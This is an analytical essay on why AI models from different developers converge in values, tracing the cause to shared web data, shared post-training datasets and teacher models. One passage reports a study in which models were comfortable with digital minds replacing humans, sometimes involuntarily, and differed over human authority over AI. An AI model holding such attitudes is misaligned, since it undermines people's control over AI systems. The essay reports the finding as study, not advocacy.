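Some models consistently gave unusual answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, while most models said cheddar and apple. It scored 1.76 bits, against 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5, a model of the same generation from the same company. Two DeepSeek models descended from the same base model differed even more, with version 3-0324 scoring 1.61 bits and version 3.2 scoring 3.23. Choices within one company therefore changed the score by far more than the gap between the average American and Chinese developer.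 But related models shared some rare answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the census, 56 most closely matched a relative, compared with 43 expected from their general tendency to give unusual answers.

Asking models for something unusual makes their answers only a little more varied. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, asking for a fruit produced four different answers and asking for an unusual fruit produced twelve, but durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the responses to the second request. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to agree on the alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent of the answers were mustard.

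Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with records of how American students had answered similar questions around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students' first responses. Only 31 per cent of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of students, but it appeared in just 3 of 828 model answers. The task was a little different for the students, who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group of people would probably have varied more.

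One of the two exceptions was "country". Two thirds of the students named their own country, the United States, while the models named it in two of 820 answers. The students agreed because they lived in the same place, and the answers of a sample from several countries would presumably have split by nationality.

The census is about favourite examples, so even perfect agreement on oak would not show whether two models agree on euthanasia. Answers were least concentrated for virtues, the category nearest to values, where the most common answer, honesty, accounted for only 23 per cent. That may reflect real differences in emphasis, or it may be that virtues, like reptiles, have no obvious typical member. The top answer for reptiles accounted for 27 per cent. A model that names courage may also still rank honesty above it when the two conflict.

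### Similar judgments

The *AI Values Dashboard*, from the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety, comes closer to measuring values by making models choose. The center shows a model two prominent people, companies or countries at a time and asks, for example, which country's growing influence it would welcome more or which person it trusts more to do the right thing. The dashboard shows results for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. Each pair appears in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, and a Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the choices into a ranking. On its scale, a gap of 400 points means that the AI model would choose the higher-ranked option ten times as often as the lower.

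According to Parikh's summary of the result, the models rank the world "nearly identically". If so, an American company with a reputation for caution, a Chinese company and a company owned by Musk have all produced models with much the same sympathies. That would be notable because people disagree about which country should gain influence.

Two models can produce similar rankings and still disagree about the closest cases, which are often the contested ones. Suppose two models rank ten countries, and the second model's list matches the first except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. The models disagree about five pairs of countries, yet the correlation between their rankings is 0.94. They agree about the other 40 pairs, but most of those could be as easy as choosing between a stable democracy and a military dictatorship.

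The method also requires models to choose and discards refusals. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's apparent preference for some nationalities' lives disappeared once it could answer "no preference", and many of the preferences on the dashboard could disappear in the same way. Two models might therefore have matching rankings even if neither has firm preferences.

*The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Toronto company Transformer Lab compared models with human opinion. Its researchers expected models built largely by US companies to reflect American views. They chose the ten World Values Survey questions on which Canadians and Americans differ most, covering topics such as religion, immigration, gender roles and confidence in government. They put these questions to versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, asking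 each model to answer as an American, as a Canadian and with no assigned identity.

Overall, the answers were closer to Canadian than to American opinion, especially on confidence in government, immigration and national pride. But all the models were closer to Americans on the importance of religion and whether most people can be trusted. Ali Asaria, one of the company's founders, suggested that developers who want a polite, tolerant assistant that trusts institutions accidentally build one with Canadian views.

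The finding is good evidence against the idea that a model simply takes on the opinions of its developer's country. Alibaba's model leaned the same way as the American ones, which fits with Haslett and colleagues' finding that American values persist in Chinese models. But the models' opinions are probably not specifically Canadian. The comparison included only two countries, so even a model that resembles Finland or New Zealand would be matched to one of those two. Asaria suggested that the models may reflect wealthy, highly educated Western populations in general, and Tao and colleagues' placement of GPT-4o beside Finland supports this.

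The evidence on Claude is also weak. Claude refused every question about its own values unless the researchers assigned it a nationality, so its answers are predictions of what Canadians and Americans would say, and its default answers are unknown. Grok answered almost every question without an assigned nationality.

Other survey results make the models look less alike. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The models differed substantially and systematically, both in their average answers and in how their answers were distributed over repeated attempts. But answers in the same language resembled each other more than answers from the same model did, so changing the language could change the answers more than changing the developer.

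The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 models in mid-2026. According to second-hand summaries, the models' answers varied, but knowing who developed a model did little to predict its answers. If the summaries are right, models do differ in their values, but adding developers is not a reliable way to get those differences.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose Canadians average 4 on a ten-point question and Americans average 7. Models that answer 2 and 5 are both closer to Canada than to the United States, but they are three points apart, as far as the two countries are. Transformer Lab would count these models as alike, while Han and Liu would count them as different. Two models can also rank options in the same order but differ in how much they approve of the options overall.

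How much models differ also depends on the kind of question. The models that Huang and colleagues tested differed more on a questionnaire than in their choices about realistic dilemmas. Han and Liu also used a questionnaire, so the large differences they report might shrink if someone tested the models' advice instead. The evidence for broad agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence for large differences, but it is much weaker for particular contested questions than for general priorities.

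Where models differ, the differences often do not follow nationality or even company. In the Smith School of Business' *the culture clash with AI bots*, a researcher describes chatbots as of February 2025. The French Mistral, the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek all put more weight on following rules, while others favoured independence of thought and action. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) examines variation among the company's own models, using 300,000 real conversations to place the values Claude expressed on four scales. One scale runs from emotional warmth to rigour, and a shift along it could change how an answer feels to a user without changing the advice.

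Some evidence suggests that models differ by company on a question people dispute. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about the long-term future, including how much control people should keep over AI. Models from different families agreed on many questions. For example, they were fairly comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even when the change is not voluntary. They split more sharply over human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and over how far to go in enforcing a pause in AI development. Gundlach calls the test exploratory. It took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and Gundlach has not yet shown that the answers hold up when the questions change.

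## What shared pretraining data does

Models from rival companies may resemble each other because they learned from much the same text. A large part of that text is web pages, which many developers get from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl reports an archive of more than 10 petabytes, with over two billion pages in a typical monthly crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that the archive holds more than 100 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. A typical model trains on between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens.

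Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* covers 47 models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 64 per cent of them trained on Common Crawl, which also supplied more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's training tokens. The organisation behind Common Crawl still quotes the 64 per cent figure. A current one is hard to get because outsiders don't know exactly what text the leading commercial models trained on.

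### One crawl, many filters

Raw Common Crawl data is full of duplicates, page code and spam, so developers usually filter it or start from a corpus that someone else has filtered. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine such public corpora, including C4, the Pile, RedPajama and FineWeb, and reports that the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are also based on Common Crawl. The corpora differ in their methods for detecting languages, removing duplicates and judging quality, but filtering cannot recover pages that Common Crawl never fetched.

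Different filters often keep the same pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between corpora in several languages and found that FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, built by two independent teams, share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish. For Tamil, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of the text in C4 has a near-duplicate in another corpus, CulturaX, while only 7 per cent of CulturaX has one in C4. It also checked eight smaller Tamil collections sentence by sentence and found that in each of seven, more than 60 per cent of the text was already in the big crawls.

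Developers can find different text if they look beyond the usual sources. *Common Corpus* (2025), which concentrated on large collections of PDF documents, reports that less than 2 per cent of its pages overlapped with those from the 1,000 biggest web domains in FineWeb.

Developers also have some freedom in what they take from the crawl. English accounts for nearly half of the pages in a typical monthly crawl but more than 90 per cent of the training data of GPT-3 and Llama 3, so much of English's dominance in those models comes from their developers' choices. Another owner could choose differently, at least for languages with plenty of text. Javanese has very little, with 600,000 tokens in the multilingual version of C4 compared with 2.7 trillion for English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

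### Why the owner drops out of the mathematics

Pretraining rewards a model for one thing, predicting the text. Let p(x) be how often continuation x follows a given passage in the training data, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term on the right, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The second, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in its data.

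Suppose that after a certain opening sentence about assisted dying, 60 per cent of the writers in the corpus go on to defend it and 40 per cent to condemn it. The entropy is 0.97 bits, and a model that splits its predictions 60–40 achieves that loss. An owner who strongly favours assisted dying might prefer a model that splits them 90–10. That model's loss is 1.42 bits, and the extra 0.45 is the divergence. Training will keep pushing the model back towards 60–40, whether the owner is Meta, Alibaba or a ministry of culture, because the owner's opinion isn't part of the loss formula.

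Two owners who pretrain on the same data therefore tend towards the same model. Their models won't be identical, because real models start from different random parameters, have limited capacity and stop training before they reach the minimum. The argument also covers only pretraining, since the owner chooses the examples and ratings used in later stages. Within pretraining, the owner influences the model mainly through p, the choice of text.

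### How far local text moves the average

Suppose shared web text favours some view 80 per cent of the time, and text from one country favours it 20 per cent of the time. If local text makes up a fraction w of the corpus, the corpus as a whole favours the view at a rate of

0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.8 − 0.6w

With 5 per cent local text, the average is 77 per cent. The developer has added a lot of local writing and moved the average by three points. Training the model on the local text five times would raise its effective share to about 21 per cent and lower the average to about 68 per cent. For the local view to become the majority view, local text has to make up more than half of what the model trains on.

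This calculation assumes the model learns only one average, but a language model predicts each continuation from the text before it. It can therefore learn that writers in Korean newspapers tend to say one thing and writers on American forums another. The 77 per cent applies only when the context gives no clue to whether the text is local or shared. If a prompt contains a detail ten times as common in local text as in shared text, the chance that the passage is local rises from 5 per cent to about 34, and the best prediction for the view falls from 77 per cent to 59. A prompt written in the local language could lower the prediction to nearly 20 per cent.

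So a model may have learned a country's outlook quite well and still not show it by default when asked a plain question in English. Conditional learning also means that if two companies train on the same multilingual text, their models will both vary from language to language, and in the same way. This fits Han and Liu's finding that answers in the same language were more alike than answers from the same model.

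### Where the favourite answers come from

The loss argument predicts that a base model will be as varied as its data. But the assistants people use are much less varied, which suggests that post-training narrows them. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked whether post-training creates the narrow preferences or brings out ones the base model already had.

They began with four models whose developers had released versions from each stage of post-training, two from the Tülu 3 family and two from OLMo 3. Each version gave 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. Answers were already very alike after supervised fine-tuning, with most requests scoring above 0.7 in average similarity. Preference optimization and a final round of reinforcement learning raised the scores only modestly. The ranking of requests by similarity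 also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

Those answers could have come from the fine-tuning examples, so Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on examples they controlled. They used 950 ordinary requests and answers plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The metaphors taught the model only the form "X is a Y". The model still favoured one comparison for every topic except hope, where its answers varied more.

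Next, they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When this was the comparison the model already favoured, it rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of the answers. When it was the model's sixth most common comparison, it appeared in between 1 and 12 per cent. The model had never made comparisons with food before, and training on them did not make it start. After training on a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

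The model did learn an odd metaphor for time when Fortier and colleagues repeated it five to seven times in the training set. Their conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but can't introduce it is too strong given that result. Seven examples in about a thousand is a small number for changing one answer. A newcomer would find it harder to know which answers to target, because the rest are likely to follow the base model's existing preferences.

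Finally, they tested three base models directly. With a bare prompt ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), Llama's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began like an assistant's reply ("Sure! Happy to help"), each model gave certain metaphors repeatedly.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | OLMo 3 7B (Ai2) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
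| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three developers' models chose a shadow to represent doubt and a bridge to represent language, as one would expect if they had learned from similar text. But they differed on nostalgia, and on time the Chinese model matched only one of the two American models.

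The opening "Sure! Happy to help" may explain some of the convergence. Recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, so a base model could have learned that such openings come before a cliché. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to converge. They didn't examine the pretraining text, and in a preliminary check, how often a comparison appeared in the corpus wasn't enough to predict which one the models would converge on. Their fine-tuning results also come from five topics and a single base model.

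### Varied base models, uniform assistants

Liu (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Alignment Tax*, where he argues that post-training causes the uniformity and pretraining doesn't. He asked the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B the same 200 factual questions, ten times each, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.58. The post-trained model gave essentially the same answer all ten times for 28.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent for the base model.

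Part of the conflict comes from Liu's measure, which groups answers by the pairs of letters they share, so two answers that make the same point in different words count as different. Across a larger set of 790 questions, the finished model's answers all fell into one group for 40 per cent of questions when Liu grouped them by wording, and for 79 per cent when Liu grouped them by meaning. Raising the length limit from 40 tokens to 200 also increased the finished model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30 on 50 of the questions. Tülu 3 scored 9.31 groups on Liu's test, close to its base model's 9.46, although Fortier and colleagues found its answers to open-ended requests highly similar in meaning.

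The rest of the conflict largely disappears if we distinguish how often a model gives its favourite answer from what that answer is. Suppose a base model compares time to a river 30 per cent of the time, to a thief 20 per cent, and to each of ten other things 5 per cent. Two of its answers will match only about 16 per cent of the time, so it looks varied. Suppose post-training then sharpens these preferences, for instance by cubing each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. River rises to 74 per cent and thief to 22, and the other ten share the rest. Two answers now match 60 per cent of the time. Post-training produced the uniformity, as Liu says, but pretraining had already made river the most likely answer, as Fortier and colleagues say.

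If two owners sharpen similar base models in this way, the models will often end up with the same favourite even if the owners share no post-training data. This doesn't always happen. The comparison that dominated in the Llama base model sometimes lost its lead in Meta's finished version. Owners also differ in how much they sharpen. On Liu's test, the finished versions of three model families averaged between 3.58 and 7.87 groups.

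Neither experiment was about values, and it is good for models to give the same answer when a question has a correct one, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. Testing whether moral leanings also carry over from base models requires experiments that fine-tune a model and then ask it contested questions.

### State media in other people's models

Political judgments are a more direct test of whether training text can override the influence of a model's owner. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies of whether news that the Chinese government scripts or selects affects models that the government neither owns nor regulates.

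Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, for long passages shared with more than 700,000 articles from state-coordinated sources. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in CulturaX. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the material in the dataset.

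Commercial developers don't release their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models. They gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

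To test causation, the researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining Chinese web text. They then asked each version about Chinese politics in Chinese. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets shifted answers in the same direction, but less. After 64,000 articles, the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web text described it as an autocratic state led by the Communist Party.

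The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so many of the shifts could be small. Still, 6,400 articles is a tiny amount of text by pretraining standards, and the mixture formula would predict almost no effect from so small a share. But these articles came last and covered the same topics as the test questions. A newcomer who continues pretraining an existing model on local text has the same advantage.

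The same pattern appears in the commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for questions that weren't about China. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures were 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 73 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88 for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. Through conditional learning, models from two American companies favour China's government more when the user writes in Chinese, and very probably neither company intended this.

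The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when prompted in its language instead of English. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations. For example, people who write in Chinese might view China more favourably even without state influence. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect in the Llama experiment than unscripted news about the same events. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that none of this shows that Beijing set out to manipulate the American models.

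These findings complicate the case for dispersal. A model that an independent developer trains on a country's web text will pick up the views of whoever dominates that text, and where the press isn't free, that may be the government. The model could then differ sharply from an American one without reflecting the range of opinion among the country's people.

### Models trained only on old text

If models are alike because they share training text, then models trained on very different text should differ. Researchers have partly tested this by training models only on writing from before a certain date. The largest of these models, talkie-1930-13b, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

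*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions adapted from old Gallup polls and the American General Social Survey. Each model finished sentences with a one-word verdict and then a reason. One sentence was about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both. The researchers sampled each answer 25 times and generally used the side the model took most often.

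The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the 12 questions, so they differed in more than talkie's old-fashioned style. Talkie, the historical model, answered that spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse". It described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This gap is much larger than any found in the comparisons between modern companies' models. Talkie's makers are AI researchers working in the 2020s, so its views on marriage came from its training data, not from its owners.

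However, Yakura and colleagues took four of their 12 moral questions from a list of survey items on which American opinion had moved furthest, so the sample wasn't neutral. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers made it choose. The two models also differ in size and post-training, which could account for some of the gap. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of training computation, which would allow a cleaner comparison. Yakura and colleagues recommend that comparison for future work.

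The historical model is also an imperfect guide to what people in 1930 thought. Its answer matched majority opinion in the oldest available poll on only five of the eight Gallup questions, and those polls date from 1936 or later. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that written records are a biased sample of the past and that training may blur the differences between the people who wrote them. Anyone who tried to capture a living community through its published writing would face the same problem, because some members write far more than others.

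A distinctive corpus also passes on its writers' prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Another model, given a neutral opening, wrote an ordinary birth notice. This is again conditional learning, so a few neutral questions could miss such views.

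Restricting the training text makes a model less capable. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. The model scored 43 per cent on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 56 per cent for talkie and 77 per cent for Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size. Some of those questions may assume modern knowledge, but much of the gap is probably due to how little old text there is. An owner who avoids the shared web to get a model with different values is likely to get a less capable model too.

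Post-training can also bring back the modern outlook that the choice of pretraining text was meant to exclude. Developers usually take their example answers from people alive today or from existing models. Luo and colleagues argue that either source would introduce modern perspectives, so they built their examples almost entirely from words in the historical documents. Talkie's makers took their examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but used another language model to judge the answers in a final round of preference optimization.

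## What shared post-training data and teacher models do

Small developers need tens of thousands of example answers to turn a base model into an assistant. Most download a published set because that is far cheaper than paying people to write one. In many of the popular sets, a commercial model wrote the answers.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied two such datasets in *Value Drifts*. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by giving OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people, and the model generated about 52,000 more. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. A model trained on either dataset learns to answer like an early OpenAI model.

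Developers can download preference data too. UltraFeedback contains several models' answers to each request, with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains pairs of answers, with the more helpful or harmless one marked. Some newer datasets record the preferences of deliberately varied populations, but UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF remain popular. A developer in Nairobi could complete every stage of post-training without asking anyone in Kenya which answers they prefer.

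Newer datasets mostly rework older ones. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 popular post-training datasets and trace their sources, and found 971 links among 430 datasets. In one collection, open-instruct-v1, 46 per cent of the entries were duplicates because the same source had entered by more than one route, but only 17 of the 83 datasets had more than 1 per cent duplicates. The number of new general-purpose datasets not built from earlier ones fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from the method, since a search that starts from popular datasets will miss recent work that nobody has reused yet. *OpenDataArena* (2025) also describes data made from scratch as scarce.

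Developers seldom choose shared datasets or teacher models for their opinions. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 cases in which one model, dataset or website fed into another. It found a stated reason in 1,014 of these cases. Developers most often wanted to widen the range of the data or improve the finished model, but they also cited efficiency and established practice. A developer who picks a dataset to make a model more fluent also gets whatever opinions the dataset contains.

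### How a teacher's defaults reach other models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on those outputs uses the same loss as pretraining but computes it only on the teacher's answers. This pushes the new model to give each answer as often as the teacher does, even if the new model's owner disagrees with the answer.

A teacher model also passes on the loss of diversity caused by its own training. In the earlier example about assisted dying, raters split 60–40, but preference optimization produced a model that gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time. A second developer who trains on that model's output has no way of knowing that 40 of the 100 raters disagreed. If each rater had instead written examples giving their own preferred answer, the new model would have tended towards a 60–40 split.

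One model's default behavior can spread to others through shared training data, as it did with WildChat. GPT-3.5 often declined to take a side on political questions. Researchers published users' conversations with it, including some about politics, and other developers used them to train models to follow instructions. Those models also learned to decline, although their developers had never decided that they should.

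An owner can interrupt this process by deleting unwanted answers or by telling the teacher which position to argue. Both require knowing that the answers contain a position, which is harder when the teacher is several steps away.

### How many models have teachers

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the models and datasets used to build four models with unusually full public documentation: OLMo 3 and DR Tulu from Ai2, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Their AI system read each model's papers, dataset descriptions and training code, then did the same for everything those sources named. For each model, between 75 and 82 per cent of the links it found led to models or datasets from other organisations, most often OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team.

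Only 28 of the 1,654 links involved one model inheriting another's parameters. In 350 links, another model or dataset helped generate, filter or rework training data. Two models can therefore look independent because they have different base models, yet share several teachers.

A few models did much of the generating, filtering and judging of training data. Across the network, Qwen2.5-32B appeared in these roles 70 times, DeepSeek-R1 43 times, Llama 3.3 70B 36 times, Qwen3-32B 33 times and GPT-4.1 32 times. These teacher models come from four companies in two countries, so small developers are not all copying one American assistant.

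Some links would surprise a model's owner. DR Tulu's main paper states that OpenAI models generated its training data, but part of the data came from a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. For some versions of OLMo 3, Qwen3-32B judged the answers to prompts that had no checkable solution. Moral questions would fall into that group, though Adhikesaven and colleagues don't report whether it contained any. Nvidia built Nemotron's reward model on a Qwen model, and a reward model can inherit leanings from the model it is built on.

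Of the 15 model families that Hong and colleagues examined, all except Mistral 7B relied at some point on a closed model, including those whose makers describe them as fully open. OpenAI was the most common source. Developers can also distil a model by accident. Claude 4 repeated false claims that Claude 3 had generated, because Anthropic had unknowingly collected Claude 3's output from the web.

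Both audits depend on what developers disclose, so they undercount the links. But the number of links gives little indication of how much each one affects values. Many of the documented examples involve mathematics and code, where a teacher model's view of abortion is unlikely to appear.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked for undisclosed teachers in the models' behaviour. They scored each candidate teacher's answers by

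f = −(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

where ℓ_S is how surprising the suspected student finds the answer, measured as its average negative log-probability per token, and ℓ_R is the same figure for an earlier version of the student. A high score means the student has moved towards that teacher since the earlier version. In controlled tests the method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students. In one series of tests, 32 training examples were enough.

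Applied to released models, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the likeliest teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top. If these rankings are right, the Chinese models that small developers use as teachers learned from other models themselves, possibly including an American one. Rawat and colleagues call the results preliminary, because the method assumes a single teacher and the candidates may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. The prompts were mostly mathematics problems, so the results can't show whether models picked up any of their teachers' opinions.

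Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest and did not publish the underlying records. It says the companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using tools. It says DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. In that case, DeepSeek used a teacher model to instil a policy that the teacher did not follow by default.

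### Two base models with one teacher

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how a shared teacher affects models that start out different. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a given answer. Among five leading chatbots, it was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy in telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They also trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B base model on answers from the Llama assistant and another on answers from the Gemma assistant, and the classifier told these apart 98.9 per cent of the time. In these experiments, the choice of teacher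 affected a model's writing more than the choice of base model did.

The classifier relies heavily on vocabulary. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each chatbot's answers, which destroys any argument, a classifier trained on the shuffled text was still right 88.9 per cent of the time. These results therefore measure differences in how the chatbots write, not in the judgments they make.

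An older comparison suggests the same thing and has the same weakness. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, had a language model rate how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, scored almost as high, at 4.17 and 4.10. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3.88, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. But ByteDance's Doubao, also Chinese, scored 3.72, and similarity scores alone don't show how much of the resemblance comes from a teacher model and how much from shared web text.

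### When a model acquires its stances

Bhatia and colleagues directly measured the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at intervals during post-training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. The models answered each question five times in their own words, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

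Their main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in a stance's average probability over a stage of training:

M(s) = v_after(s) − v_before(s)

Here v(s) is the average probability of stance s across all answers on a topic. If a model's answers on immigration go from 30 to 50 per cent neutral, the drift towards neutrality is 0.20. A second measure, drift time, is the share of training steps that pass before v(s) comes close to its highest or lowest value.

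Supervised fine-tuning changed stances a lot, and quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, while training the same base model on Alpaca raised neutrality by 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15. The WildChat drift time was only 0.09, but that is still roughly 70,000 training examples, many more than the thousand or so that Fortier and colleagues used when they failed to change most of Llama's favourite metaphors.

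The models copied the balance of opinion in their training examples. Of the WildChat conversations that touched on the test topics, 72.3 per cent were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples on those topics were supportive. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach a view of immigration.

However, much of what the models copied may be a style of answering rather than a set of values. When Bhatia and colleagues looked more closely at 500 neutral WildChat conversations, they found that 62 per cent were refusals, which reveal no judgment, and only 38 per cent weighed both sides. Alpaca's supportive answers span topics as different as religious belief, the death penalty and LGBTQ+ rights. Few people support all of these, so the pattern probably reflects a habit of agreeing more than a political outlook. The choice of dataset still matters to a user who asks about immigration.

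Preference optimization usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues continued training their models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with three common algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a separate reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) and SimPO, a simplified version of it, learn directly from the preference pairs. On UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.11 with PPO, 0.02 with DPO and 0.18 with SimPO.

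The researchers trace the small changes to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. The arithmetic of DPO shows why such pairs teach a model little about values. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, compared with the same gap before training. The log-probability of any answer splits into two parts:

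log P(answer) = log P(stance) + log P(wording | stance)

If both answers support immigration, they have the same log P(stance), which cancels when one answer's log probability is subtracted from the other's. Only the wording terms remain, so the loss does not push the model to become more or less supportive. In practice, stances can still move a little, because adjusting the parameters to favour one wording also affects other answers.

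The resulting drift isn't minimal in every case, although Bhatia and colleagues describe it that way. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The evidence supports the looser rule that fine-tuning examples usually shape a model's stances more than standard preference data does.

### Preference data with a real contrast

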